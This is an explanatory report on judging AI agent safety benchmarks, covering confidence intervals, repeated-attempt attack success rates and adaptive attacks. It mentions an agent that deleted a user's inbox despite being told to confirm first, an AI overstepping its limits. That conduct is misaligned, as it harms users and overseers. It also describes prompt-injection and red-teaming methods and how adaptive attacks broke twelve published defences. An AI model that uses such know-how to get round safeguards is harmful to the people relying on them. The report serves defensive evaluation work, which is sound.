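AgentHarm tests agents against malicious users and InjecAgent tests them against attacks by outsiders, so nobody should expect the same models to do best on both. Wang and colleagues say that such disagreement doesn't make either benchmark invalid. It is a mistake, though, to use a score from one to judge the risk that the other measures.

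Desai and colleagues make a similar point with the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborns. It combines five signs that need not rise and fall together. So a total can be useful even when its parts are unrelated, provided the parts and their weights suit the decision. An invoice agent and a public chatbot face different dangers, so one set of weights is unlikely to suit both.

Wang and colleagues report that GPT-4.1-nano scored 0.94 on InjecAgent and 0.42 on AgentHarm, while Nova-Pro scored 0.60 and 0.75. Both models average about 0.68, but GPT-4.1-nano looks like the better choice for an agent that reads outsiders' invoices and takes orders only from a few trusted employees, while Nova-Pro looks better for an assistant that anyone can instruct but that reads no outside documents.

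Wang and colleagues recommend treating each score as a "typed signal", which means also reporting what the benchmark targets, whether the model was acting or judging, how the scorer works and what kinds of errors it makes. A profile for the invoice agent might list its resistance to doctored invoices, its refusal of fraudulent requests from staff and its success at ordinary work, with the benchmark used for each.

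There is some evidence that an agent's score on one safety benchmark can predict its results on similar tests. After adjusting for general ability, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of +0.72 between safety on AgentHarm and resistance to jailbreaks on a separate test. The 95% interval is wide, from +0.17 to +0.97, and the two tests overlap because both measure compliance with harmful requests. AgentHarm's correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks was only +0.13. A good AgentHarm score is therefore a reason to expect resistance to similar misuse, but it is weak evidence of other kinds of safety.

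A profile can also mislead, because its category names may imply more than the tests measure. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks with the same safety label, such as "refusal" or "bias", often ranked models quite differently. In one analysis, the similarity of two benchmarks was better predicted by whether both used a language model as the judge than by whether they were meant to measure the same thing. "Prompt injection: 95%" is therefore too vague, even as one line of a profile.

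Wang and colleagues also did not test whether buyers choose better with several scores than with one. Someone still has to turn the scores into a decision. One way is to set a minimum for each danger that matters, then compare usefulness and price among the agents that pass. Separate minimums would stop an agent from making up for poor resistance to injection with a high score for refusing malicious users' requests. Microsoft offers a simple version of this approach, letting customers pick the highest-quality model that meets a safety threshold.

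### Dangers that few benchmarks test

Even a long profile can only include dangers that somebody has tested for. Li and colleagues sorted their 40 benchmarks by the main risks each one addresses, and some benchmarks fall under more than one.

| Risk | Benchmarks mainly about it |
|---|---|
| Several agents interacting | 9 |
| Memory and stored information | 7 |
| Autonomy and loss of control | 6 |
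| Privacy | 6 |
| Prompt injection | 5 |
| Mistakes in using tools | 5 |
| Deliberate misuse | 4 |
| Pursuing goals in unacceptable ways | 4 |
| Effects on the surrounding environment | 3 |
| Robustness and reliability | 0 |

The last row covers ordinary failures, such as inventing a bank account number, letting an early mistake spread through later steps, or handling a request safely in one wording and unsafely in another. Seven benchmarks touch on these problems, but none makes them its main subject. For an invoice agent, these failures could easily cost more than fraud.

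The counts also overstate how well benchmarks cover the other risks. The benchmarks devoted to memory all test attacks, such as planting false information for the agent to retrieve later, and none tests whether an agent loses a safety instruction when it condenses a long history. Li and colleagues cite an agent that deleted a user's inbox after being told to confirm before acting. An invoice agent could lose a rule about payments above €10,000 in the same way, without any attacker.

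Of the 40 benchmarks, 34 run in simplified test environments, and only two weight failures by severity. None systematically measures how safety changes over extended use. The catalogue ends in March 2026, so newer benchmarks may have filled some of these gaps. The first author made the initial classifications alone, but a few debatable classifications would not easily explain why none of the 40 was found to measure safety over extended use.

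Some dangers lie outside the agent. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, argue that safety depends on the people and systems around a model as well as the model itself, so it is not a single quantity that the model has. The paper presents no new measurements, but one of its examples applies directly to the invoice agent. A company may require an employee to approve every payment, but the approval protects nobody if the employee has no time to open the invoices.

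## How much can be concluded from a limited number of test runs?

Even a good test of the right danger has a limited number of runs, and another set would give a slightly different score. The invoice vendor's agent failed ten of 500 runs, or 2%. Its true failure rate, meaning the rate over an unlimited number of runs of the same kind, could be lower or higher.

### Ten failures in 500 runs

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate about 95 times in 100. The calculation is simplest if the 500 runs are independent, meaning that the result of one run doesn't help predict the result of any other.

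With a failure rate p over n runs, the textbook interval is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). For the vendor this is 0.02 ± 0.012, or about 0.8% to 3.2%. The formula relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. The formula works badly when failures are rare. If an agent never fails during the test runs, p is 0 and the interval has no width, which wrongly implies that the agent is certain never to fail.

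Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, checked the formula on simulated tests with known true rates. With 100 cases per test, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also chooses the Wilson interval for pass/fail results in small samples.

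The Wilson interval has a centre and a half-width, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence:

centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) / (1 + z²/n)

For the vendor, z²/n is 3.84/500 = 0.0077. The centre is (0.02 + 0.0038) / 1.0077 = 0.0237. The square root is 0.00656, so the half-width is 1.96 × 0.00656 / 1.0077 = 0.0128. The interval for the failure rate runs from about 1.1% to 3.6%, so "98% safe" becomes "about 96% to 99% safe". This range allows only for chance, not for mistakes by the judge or attacks that nobody tried.

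### Fifty scenarios, ten runs each

If the vendor's runs consist of 50 scenarios repeated ten times, they are probably not independent. An invoice that fools the agent once is likely to fool it again, so the tenth run of a scenario adds less information than the first.

The within-scenario correlation, ρ, measures how alike the runs of one scenario are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than runs of different scenarios, and 1 if they always agree. With m runs per scenario, the design effect is the factor by which repetition shrinks the useful sample:

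design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

If ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, and the 500 runs are equivalent to about 500 / 5.5 = 91 independent runs. With n = 91 and p still at 2%, the Wilson interval is about 0.5% to 7.4%.

The vendor can estimate ρ from where the failures fell:

| Where the ten failures fell | ρ | Effective sample | 95% interval for the failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in each of ten scenarios | about 0 | 500 | 1.1% to 3.6% |
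| Seven in one scenario, three in another | about 0.5 | 91 | 0.5% to 7.4% |
| All ten in one scenario | 1 | 50 | 0.4% to 10.5% |

Ten failures are too few to estimate ρ precisely, so these intervals are rough, though still much better than intervals with no correction. When Bowyer and colleagues simulated small tests with grouped questions, only a Bayesian model that included the groups reliably gave the right coverage.

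Extra repeats don't solve the problem. If ρ is 0.5 and the vendor runs each of the 50 scenarios 1,000 times, the 50,000 runs give an effective sample of about 100. Running 500 different scenarios once each would take far fewer runs and be more informative.

Developers do use designs like the vendor's. Anthropic tested its model Claude Opus 4.5 on 49 malicious coding prompts, ran each ten times, and reported that the model refused 77.80% of the time. If the 490 runs were independent, the interval would be 74% to 81%. With a correlation of 0.5 between runs of the same prompt, it would be 68% to 85%, which is too wide to justify reporting two decimal places.

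When each scenario is repeated many times, even a weak correlation between attempts at the same scenario can make the interval much wider. In a test of the later Opus 5 operating a computer, Anthropic gave an automated attacker 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios. The attack success rate (ASR) was 0.54% (15 successes in 2,800 attempts), and all 15 successes came from one scenario. The correlation is only about 0.07, but with 200 attempts per scenario the design effect is about 15, which widens the interval from 0.3%–0.9% to roughly 0.1%–3.0%.

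Whether to make this correction depends on what the buyer wants to know. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), guidance that NIST published as AI 800-3, uses data from 22 models on three benchmarks. It distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", performance on the exact questions in the test, from "generalized accuracy", performance on the wider population of similar questions (NIST, *New Report*). Generalized accuracy has wider intervals because the test contains only a sample of that population.

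Suppose all ten of the vendor's failures came from one scenario that fails every time. The failure rate on these 50 scenarios is then almost exactly 2%, and more repeats would barely change it. But the finance director's suppliers will send different invoices. For invoices of the same general kind, the vendor has found one bad scenario in 50, which gives an interval of 0.4% to 10.5%. A buyer nearly always needs this wider interval, and even it assumes that the 50 scenarios are a fair sample of the invoices the company will receive.

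Keller and colleagues recommend statistical models that estimate how difficult each question is and separate the variation between questions from the variation between repeats of the same question. NIST gives the example of two reasoning tasks on which a set of AI models averaged about 83%. On the task involving simple tables, the models were fairly consistent across repeats of each question but did much better on some questions than others. On the task involving logical fallacies, they were less consistent across repeats. For an invoice agent, the first pattern would suggest looking for the kinds of invoice that reliably cause trouble, and the second would suggest that the agent might occasionally get any invoice wrong.

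### When nothing fails

If an agent passes every run, its true failure rate may still be above zero. Suppose the rate is p. The chance of n independent runs with no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of p at which such a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The rule of three approximates the limit as 3/n. For small p, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, and the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, so np is about 3.

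| Independent cases, no failures | Exact upper limit | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 19.3% | 21.4% |
| 40 | 7.2% | 7.5% |
| 129 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

These limits are one-sided, so the whole 5% chance of error is on the high side. The two-sided limit for 129 cases is a little higher, at about 2.8%.

The row for 129 applies to the browser result for Opus 5 that The Decoder reported, which Anthropic measured with its strongest safeguards on. The result is consistent with attacks succeeding in up to about 2.3% of scenarios, for that set of attacks and others drawn from the same source.

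Each scenario had ten attempts, but a seller can't divide 3 by all 1,290 attempts and advertise a limit of 0.23%, because attempts at the same scenario aren't independent. In Anthropic's test without the safeguards, 3.70% of attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, or about 48. If the attempts were independent, those successes would have been spread over about 40 scenarios, but they came from 11. Anthropic also ran the test both with and without the model's extended thinking, but this doesn't double the sample, because both versions faced the same 129 scenarios.

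It also helps to compare a zero with results for other models. With the same safeguards on, attacks succeeded in none of the 129 scenarios against Opus 5 and in one against the previous model, Opus 4.8. A difference of one scenario is no evidence that Opus 5 is safer with safeguards, although it did much better than Opus 4.8 without them.

Zero failures in a small number of tests is even weaker evidence. When every attack on Opus 4.5 operating a computer failed in one setting, Anthropic said that the model had "fully saturated" the benchmark. The other percentages for 200 attempts are all multiples of one fourteenth, which implies 14 scenarios, and zero failures in 14 is consistent with a true failure rate of 19%. Anthropic sensibly responded by planning stronger attacks.

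A finance director who wants 95% confidence that fewer than one doctored invoice in 1,000 will succeed needs a test of about 3,000 different doctored invoices in which none succeeds. Few benchmarks are close to that size.

### How the attack success rate grows with more attempts

An attacker can usually try more than once, and ASR at k counts a scenario as broken if any of k attempts succeeds. If every attempt had the same, independent chance of success p, then all k would fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, which gives:

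ASR at k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Measured results often fall well below this curve. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports November 2025 figures from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. With p = 0.047, the formula predicts 38% within ten and 99% within 100.

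As with GPT 5.6 Sol, the likely reason is that some scenarios are more vulnerable than others. Attackers break the easy scenarios within a few attempts, and further successes there don't count because each scenario is counted only once. The remaining attempts go into scenarios where they have little or no chance of success. Whenever the chance of success differs between scenarios, the formula overstates ASR at k for independent attempts.

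Two invented mixtures of scenarios fit the Opus 4.5 figures much better than the formula does:

| | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured | 4.7% | 33.6% | 63% | not measured |
| Same chance everywhere | 4.7% | 38% | 99% | 100% |
| 7.5% chance in 63% of scenarios, none in the rest | 4.7% | 34% | 63% | 63% |
| 8.4% chance in 55% of scenarios, 0.2% in the rest | 4.7% | 33% | 63% | 94% |

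The two mixtures give similar results up to 100 attempts, but at 1,000 attempts one stays at 63% and the other reaches 94%. Nobody can calculate the rest of the curve from its beginning, so the tester has to measure it, at least up to the number of attempts that a real attacker could make. An attacker who learns from each failure could also do better than the formula predicts.

A tester who has logged the results of ten attempts per scenario can calculate ASR at any k up to 10, but not ASR at 20. If one of the ten attempts succeeded in a scenario, a random five of them would include the success half the time, so that scenario's ASR at 5 is 50%. The overall ASR at 5 is the average across scenarios.

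The formula's prediction can be far from the measured rate even when single attempts rarely work. In a coding environment, Anthropic measured an attack success rate of 0.3% against Opus 4.5 with one attempt and 10.0% with 200. The formula predicts 45% for 200 attempts. Reporting that prediction would have made the seller's product look more vulnerable than it measured, while quoting only the 0.3% would have hidden the effect of repeated attempts from the buyer.

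The Opus 4.5 figures are now mainly useful as a worked example. By July 2026, Anthropic had retired the Gray Swan benchmark behind them because recent Claude models scored too close to the maximum to be told apart. Anthropic has since described a later model, Mythos 5.1, as its most robust on the replacement benchmark.

### Comparing two agents

A buyer usually wants to know which of two agents is safer. The vendor's agent failed ten of 500 runs. Suppose a rival failed 20 of 500. If all the runs are independent, a Wilson-based interval for the difference in failure rates goes from −0.2 to +4.3 percentage points, where a positive number means the vendor's agent failed less often. The interval just includes zero, so chance could explain the gap. With the design effect of 5.5 for both agents, the interval widens to about −4 to +8 points.

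The interval for the difference between the two agents' results is the one to ask for, because their separate 95% intervals can overlap slightly even when that difference is statistically significant. Many readers mistakenly conclude that the agents are equally safe if the separate intervals overlap.

Bayesian methods give an answer that is easier to use, the probability that one model is better than another. Bowyer and colleagues calculate it by first treating all failure rates as equally likely, then updating on the test results. For the two invoice agents, the probability that the vendor's has the lower failure rate is about 96% if the runs are independent, and about 75% with the smaller effective samples. At 75%, a buyer might reasonably choose the vendor's agent if the prices are the same, but not pay much extra for it.

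In Anthropic's coding tests, the attacker had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios and succeeded at least once in 13 scenarios against Opus 5 and in seven against Sonnet 5, both with extended thinking. The interval for the difference is about −4 to +33 points, so the result favours Sonnet 5 but doesn't establish that it is more resistant. Someone who treated the 8,000 attempts per model as independent would compare about 45 successes for Opus 5 with 25 for Sonnet 5 and wrongly call the difference clearly significant.

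Both models faced the same 40 scenarios, so a buyer could use a paired comparison, which counts only the scenarios where one model was broken and the other was not. If the seven scenarios that broke Sonnet 5 also broke Opus 5, the models differ in six scenarios, and all six favour Sonnet 5. Chance alone would produce a split at least that lopsided about 3% of the time. If the two sets don't overlap at all, the split is 13 to seven, and the figure rises to about 26%. The totals are the same in both cases, so a buyer needs the result for each scenario to compare the agents properly.

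The same results suggest how large the noise is. When Anthropic added a safeguard that screens incoming text, the number of scenarios in which attacks broke Mythos 5 rose from eight to 11. The safeguard is unlikely to have made the model easier to attack. In the computer-use tests, Anthropic called a rise from 0.39% to 0.43% "not distinguishable from noise" because it came from one extra success. Its tables still print the best score in bold, with a note that the bolding does not account for the margin of error.

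In the browser tests without safeguards, attacks succeeded in 81 of 129 scenarios against Opus 4.8 and 11 of 129 against Opus 5. That difference is large enough for a careful buyer to accept without further calculation, at least for those scenarios. But NIST warns that two models may differ significantly on the questions in a benchmark without differing significantly on the wider population of similar questions.

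### The best of several runs

All these intervals assume that the vendor would have published any result. Suppose an agent's true failure rate is 3%. In a test of 500 independent runs, it has about an 11% chance of failing ten times or fewer, which is enough to support the claim "98% safe". If the vendor runs the whole test five times and publishes only the best result, the chance rises to 46%. With ten tests, it is 70%.

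Each of the vendor's results would be true, and an auditor who checked the published result would find 490 passes in the log. Reporting every test or pooling the results would correct this. Pooling five tests with 75 failures in 2,500 independent runs would give an interval of 2.4% to 3.7% for the failure rate, which excludes the 2% that the vendor wanted to advertise.

Buyers who pick the best-scoring of several agents are also likely to overestimate its pass rate. If ten agents all have a true failure rate of 3% and each takes the 500-run test, the best of them will typically fail only about nine times. Its measured pass rate will then be about 98%, although its true rate is 97%. Ten agents also make 45 pairs, so testing every pair at the 5% significance level would find about two false differences on average. Buyers can get a score that the selection hasn't inflated by testing the chosen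 agent again on new scenarios before signing the contract.

### One ruinous failure

A failure rate counts every failure equally, however serious. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* describes a public attack competition in which one attack makes an email agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read, so the user misses it. Another makes a coding agent put a backdoor into the user's software. The competition counted each as one of its 8,648 successful attacks.

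Suppose nine of the invoice agent's ten failures were invoices filed under the wrong month, which cost €50 each to correct, and the tenth was a payment of €200,000 to a criminal. The total loss is €200,450, or about €401 per run. The rival's 20 failures were all misfiled invoices, so its loss is €1,000, or €2 per run. Measured by loss per run, the agent with the 96% pass rate looks about 200 times better than the one with 98%, almost entirely because of one failure.

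But rare events are just what a small test measures worst. One ruinous payment in 500 independent runs gives a Wilson interval of about 0.04% to 1.1%, which at €200,000 each means anything from about €70 to €2,200 per run. The rival made no ruinous payments in 500 runs, but by the rule of three its true rate could be as high as 0.6%, or €1,200 per run. The test gives the finance director a reason to prefer the rival, and a better reason to ask for more tests of the payment step. (These are costs per test run. Real mail should contain far fewer doctored invoices than a security test does.)

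Weighting failures by harm also requires someone to choose the weights, and a vendor could choose convenient ones. A simpler method is to count each class of failure separately, with its own interval, and set a separate limit for the ruinous class. Another is to test only for serious harm. Anthropic's replacement for the retired benchmark has 28 scenarios, all involving irreversible actions such as destroying data or making unintended payments. A failure there is harder to dismiss as a clerical error, but with so few scenarios, the upper limit on an agent's failure rate would be about 10% even if it passed them all.

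## How well does a pass rate predict resistance to attackers who adapt?

A pass rate is an average over attacks that the tester chose, but an attacker needs only one that works. Suppose the invoice vendor tests its agent with 100 doctored invoices, of which two always work and the rest never do. The attack success rate (ASR) is 2%, but a criminal who finds either of those two invoices can use it successfully against every company that uses the agent.

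In symbols, let p(a) be the chance that attack a succeeds against the agent. A benchmark with n fixed attacks reports the average:

ASR = (p(a₁) + p(a₂) + … + p(aₙ)) / n

An attacker who can find out what works will use the attack with the largest p(a), and can search all possible attacks, including ones the benchmark's author never thought of. That maximum is at least as high as the average and may be far higher, so a low average doesn't rule out a high maximum.

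Running more tests of the same kind doesn't show how well an agent resists attackers who adapt. Even 3,000 clean runs support conclusions only about attacks produced the same way as those tested. An attacker who rewrites an invoice after each failure produces attacks in a different way.

Averaging over scenarios hides the ones where an agent is most vulnerable, and an attacker who can choose the target will choose one of those. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) describes a benchmark in which one program attacks an agent and another defends it. The researchers ran a basic attacker against a basic defender 50 times in each of 21 scenarios, using the open model gpt-oss-20b. Attacks succeeded more than 70% of the time in seven scenarios, between 22% and 48% of the time in five, and less than 20% of the time in nine, including three where no attack worked.

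### How hard did the attacker try?

Security tests of agents differ mainly in what the attacker knows, what resources the attacker has, and whether the attacker can change the attack after it fails. The tests fall into roughly five levels of strength.

- **Static templates.** The benchmark's author writes a few standard attacks and inserts different goals into them. Most published results on AgentDojo and InjecAgent come from tests like this.
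- **Replayed human attacks.** The tester collects attacks that people have used successfully on some models and runs them on others. They are more inventive than templates, but nobody revises them when they fail.
- **Automated adaptive attackers.** A program proposes an attack, observes the result and tries again, often hundreds of times.
- **Live human red teams.** People attack the system itself and change their approach as they learn.
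- **Informed testers with a large budget.** Experts know how the safeguards work and have plenty of time and computing power.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) argues that only the last kind of test meets the usual standard in computer security, that a defence should hold even if the attacker knows its design. The paper also provides some evidence for ranking human attackers above automated ones. On a selected subset of its tests, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time.

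But that was a competition with more than 500 participants. A single consultant working for one afternoon could easily do worse than a well-trained program, so "tested by human experts" means little unless the seller adds how many experts there were, how long they had and what they knew.

### What known attacks can show

VentureBeat reports that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 has a single section on prompt injection, which covers known attacks against connectors, the links between the model and outside services. A good result is useful because many criminals copy published attacks, but it doesn't show how the model would handle an attack that OpenAI hadn't seen.

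Even known attacks can expose a weakness that an ordinary safety test misses. The jailbreak benchmark by Maple and colleagues gives eight chat models the same 264 harmful requests twice, first as written and then rewritten with known jailbreaks. The difference is the Resilience Gap:

Resilience Gap = safe share without attack − safe share under attack

Unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. The largest increases were in violent crime and weapons of mass harm, so a model's good behaviour on plain requests was a poor predictor of some of the most serious dangers.

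The average gap combines different results for small and large models. The three models with 31 billion parameters or fewer had a mean gap of about 21 points. If the overall figure is a simple average of the eight models, the five larger ones had a mean gap of about zero. Three of those five had a negative gap, meaning they gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without it.

A seller could present a negative gap as proof of exceptional resistance. Resistance may explain the gap, but Maple and colleagues give several other possible explanations. The model may not have understood the rewritten request, and a more capable successor could understand it and comply. The judge may have made different mistakes on the two sets of responses, or the text-generation settings may have affected the two sets differently. The model may also have learned to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak,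 which would protect it less against harmful requests in ordinary language.

A tester could check the last explanation by putting harmless requests into the same jailbreaks and counting the refusals. Reading a sample of the replies would show whether the model had understood what it was refusing.

A report that gives the gap also needs to give the two rates behind it. A model whose unsafe response rate rises from 1% to 9% under attack has a gap of eight points, while one that goes from 30% to 31% has a gap of one. The second model has the smaller gap but responds unsafely far more often, both with and without an attack.

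This benchmark uses a fixed set of attacks, each sent as a single message to a model without tools. It therefore can't show how an agent would respond to an attacker who keeps the conversation going or hides instructions in an invoice.

### Twelve defences that had looked strong

The best evidence that static tests can mislead comes from Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most with an originally reported ASR near zero. For each defence, they adapted the kind of attack they thought most likely to work and ran it with ample computing power. They also ran a public competition for human attackers.

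| Approach | Defence | ASR under automated adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions to the model | Spotlighting | above 95% |
| | Prompt Sandwiching | above 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Training on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | every case tested |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Filters that screen text | Protect AI Detector | above 90% |
| | PromptGuard | above 90% |
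| | Model Armor | above 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Secret checks for signs of an attack | Data Sentinel | every case tested |
| | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the defence |

The results for Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching are especially clear because both defences were tested on AgentDojo with static and adaptive attacks. The attack success rate was as low as 1% with the benchmark's own static attacks and above 95% with the adaptive attack. MetaSecAlign had a reported rate of 2% on AgentDojo, which the adaptive attack raised to 96%. A buyer who read that one of these defences stopped 98% or 99% of attacks on AgentDojo would have learned very little about how well it resists attackers who adapt.

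Nasr and colleagues think the designers fitted their defences too closely to known attacks. Public collections of attacks are small, and many designers use examples from them to build or train a defence. A spam filter fitted too closely to last year's spam still catches some of this year's, but an attacker will look for whatever the defence doesn't cover. The researchers say that defences with near-zero attack success rates on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break with new attacks.

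MELON reports that the same kind of automated attack succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about the defence and 95% of the time when the attacker had full knowledge of it. Keeping safeguards secret may give a vendor some protection, but in this case most attacks succeeded even without knowledge of the defence.

These results have limits. The 12 defences faced different tasks and attackers, and Nasr and colleagues warn against comparing them, so PIGuard's 71% doesn't show that it is the best filter. Most of the 12 came from research papers, and the main tests tested each one separately, while a commercial agent may combine several safeguards with limits on what it can do. However, the researchers could still get past combined filters.

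Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take. That effort matters to a buyer, because a filter that stops crude attacks and forces a criminal to spend a week on the rest is worth having. They also call filters useful but limited. An attack success rate of 95% in their tests does not mean that 95% of real attacks will succeed.

*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) later found much the same for agents that browse websites. The attacker knew how each defence worked but couldn't see inside it, and had up to ten rounds to revise each attack. On average, attacks succeeded 91.87% of the time across ten defence set-ups for agents that see only screenshots, and 91.99% of the time across 11 set-ups for agents that also receive a list of the page's buttons and fields.

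Zhang and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the agent completed the attacker's final step, such as downloading a file, before any alarm, so partial successes don't explain the high success rates. But the attacks all had a similar design and the websites were local copies, so the averages may not apply to other kinds of attack.

### What live attackers found

Public competitions let people attack current models directly. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) used the results of one such competition to build the Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark, which contains 4,700 successful attacks across 44 scenarios. It then tested 19 models on the benchmark. After about 10 to 100 attacks per scenario, most of the agents had broken their rules in nearly every scenario.

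The Opus 4.5 results for repeated attempts came from ART, before Anthropic's models saturated the benchmark. At the time, The Decoder reported attack success rates as high as 92% for rival models. Anthropic's models clearly improved at resisting the attacks in ART, but testing whether they had also improved against new attacks required collecting new ones.

The next large competition, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, ran for three weeks with a prize pool of $40,000. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. No model escaped. Opus 4.5 did best by every measure, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst in the competition itself:

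| Measure | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that succeeded | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| Scenarios with at least one success | 13 of 37 (35%) | 37 of 37 (100%) |
| Replayed attacks that succeeded | 2.5% | 45% |

Attackers succeeded in only 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts against Opus 4.5, but they succeeded at least once in more than a third of the scenarios. For every model, the number of successes grew roughly in line with the number of attempts, so the attackers showed no sign of running out of ideas when the competition ended.

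The rate per attempt also depends on who took part. It includes beginners' failures and people's rough first tries, while a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results. Inviting more beginners would probably have lowered every model's ASR without making any model safer.

The researchers call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable the models are to single-turn attacks, because real attackers rarely know as much as the participants did. Participants could see the agent's whole conversation and knew exactly which harmful action to aim for.

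The attack success rate (ASR) isn't a strict upper bound. A more skilled attacker with the same access could succeed more often, and the rules excluded attacks that continue over several turns. In most scenarios, an attack also counted as a success only if the agent's final reply didn't reveal it. Under that rule, an invoice agent that pays a criminal and then mentions the payment in its daily summary doesn't add to the ASR, even though the money is gone. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, roughly twice its official ASR.

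### Whose attacks are in the benchmark?

After the competition, the researchers replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. Success rates ranged from 2.5% for Opus 4.5 to 53% for Qwen3 VL 235B. These rates are higher than in the competition because every replayed attack had already worked at least once.

Attack success rates depended heavily on which model the attacks had originally broken. The 44 attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. A tester who collects attacks from weak models and replays them on a strong one will therefore get a very low attack success rate, even if a determined attacker could break the strong model.

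Single attack attempts against Opus 4.5 have had at least four different success rates. One comes from Anthropic's automated attacker, which the company says tries and combines many techniques that already work.

| Test of Opus 4.5 | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| All attempts in the 2026 competition | 0.5% |
| Replayed attacks from that competition | 2.5% |
| ART benchmark | 4.7% |
| Anthropic's automated attacker, in a browser without safeguards | 8.0% |

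The scenarios and settings differ, so the table can't show which attacker was best. But a vendor could truthfully quote any of these rates as the model's single-attempt ASR, and the highest is 16 times the lowest.

CAISI, which helped analyse the competition, concludes that security evaluations must keep changing because attackers look for new methods and tailor them to their targets. It made the same point in January 2025 when it described its own tests of agent hijacking, its term for prompt injection against agents. It considers competitions especially useful for testing models that resist known attacks well, because static tests no longer reveal many weaknesses in them.

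### The newest models do much better

Frontier models have become much better at resisting replayed attacks. ART's replacement benchmark, which Gray Swan built from its competitions, had 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios when Anthropic released Opus 5 in July 2026. The attack success rate against Opus 5 was 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% within 15, down from 0.5% and 5.5% for Opus 4.8. For Muse Spark, the best model from another developer, the rate was 16.5% within 15 attempts, according to Anthropic.

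By September the benchmark had grown to 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios, and Anthropic published new rates:

| Model | 1 attempt | Within 10 | Within 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The best rival, Gemini 3.7 Flash, was at 9.2% within 15 attempts, and most others were between 24% and 53%. Differences this large help a buyer choose between models, and they are hard to attribute to luck or a quirk of one scenario.

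The attack success rate against Opus 5 within 15 attempts rose from 2.0% to 4.8% in about two months, although the model was nominally the same. Anthropic had added scenarios and attacks to the benchmark. It had also switched on classifiers that pass some requests to an older model, but these made little difference to Fable 5 or Fable 5.1 on this benchmark, so the new attacks are the likelier explanation. A seller who still quotes 2.0% is accurately reporting a result from the earlier, easier version of the test.

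Neither figure is an upper limit on what a live attacker could achieve. The "15 attempts" came from a fixed collection of attacks, and nobody chose the second attack based on how Opus 5 responded to the first. Gray Swan picked attacks that had worked on several models, which makes the collection stronger than a random sample. But Anthropic reports results only for models that were not targets in the competitions, because attackers tailor their attacks to the targets. This makes the comparison between models fairer, but it also means that every model in the chart faced attacks that people had designed for other models.

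For earlier models, Anthropic had also reported a live test in which outsiders could attack the newest model for a reward. It was still setting up that test when it released Opus 5, so the July results included replayed attacks and automated attackers, but no live human attacks on Opus 5 from that programme.

The newest Opus model seems to have kept these gains. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released later in September, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt injection test. Anthropic warns that the model is more likely than earlier ones to follow some malicious instructions. The model also refused malicious requests from users less often than any other model in that comparison, so the gains against outsiders' attacks did not extend to misuse by users.

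### One model, two attackers

Anthropic's September results include a direct test of what happens when the attacker improves. The attacker in Anthropic's coding tests, with its 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios, is a Gray Swan program called Shade. Gray Swan has since built a stronger version, with longer training on more varied attacks. Anthropic reported both, on the same scenarios and without its filter for prompt injections:

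| Model, with extended thinking | Earlier attacker: attempts | Earlier attacker: scenarios | Stronger attacker: attempts | Stronger attacker: scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 19.47% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 90.93% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 31 of 40 | 86.87% | 40 of 40 |

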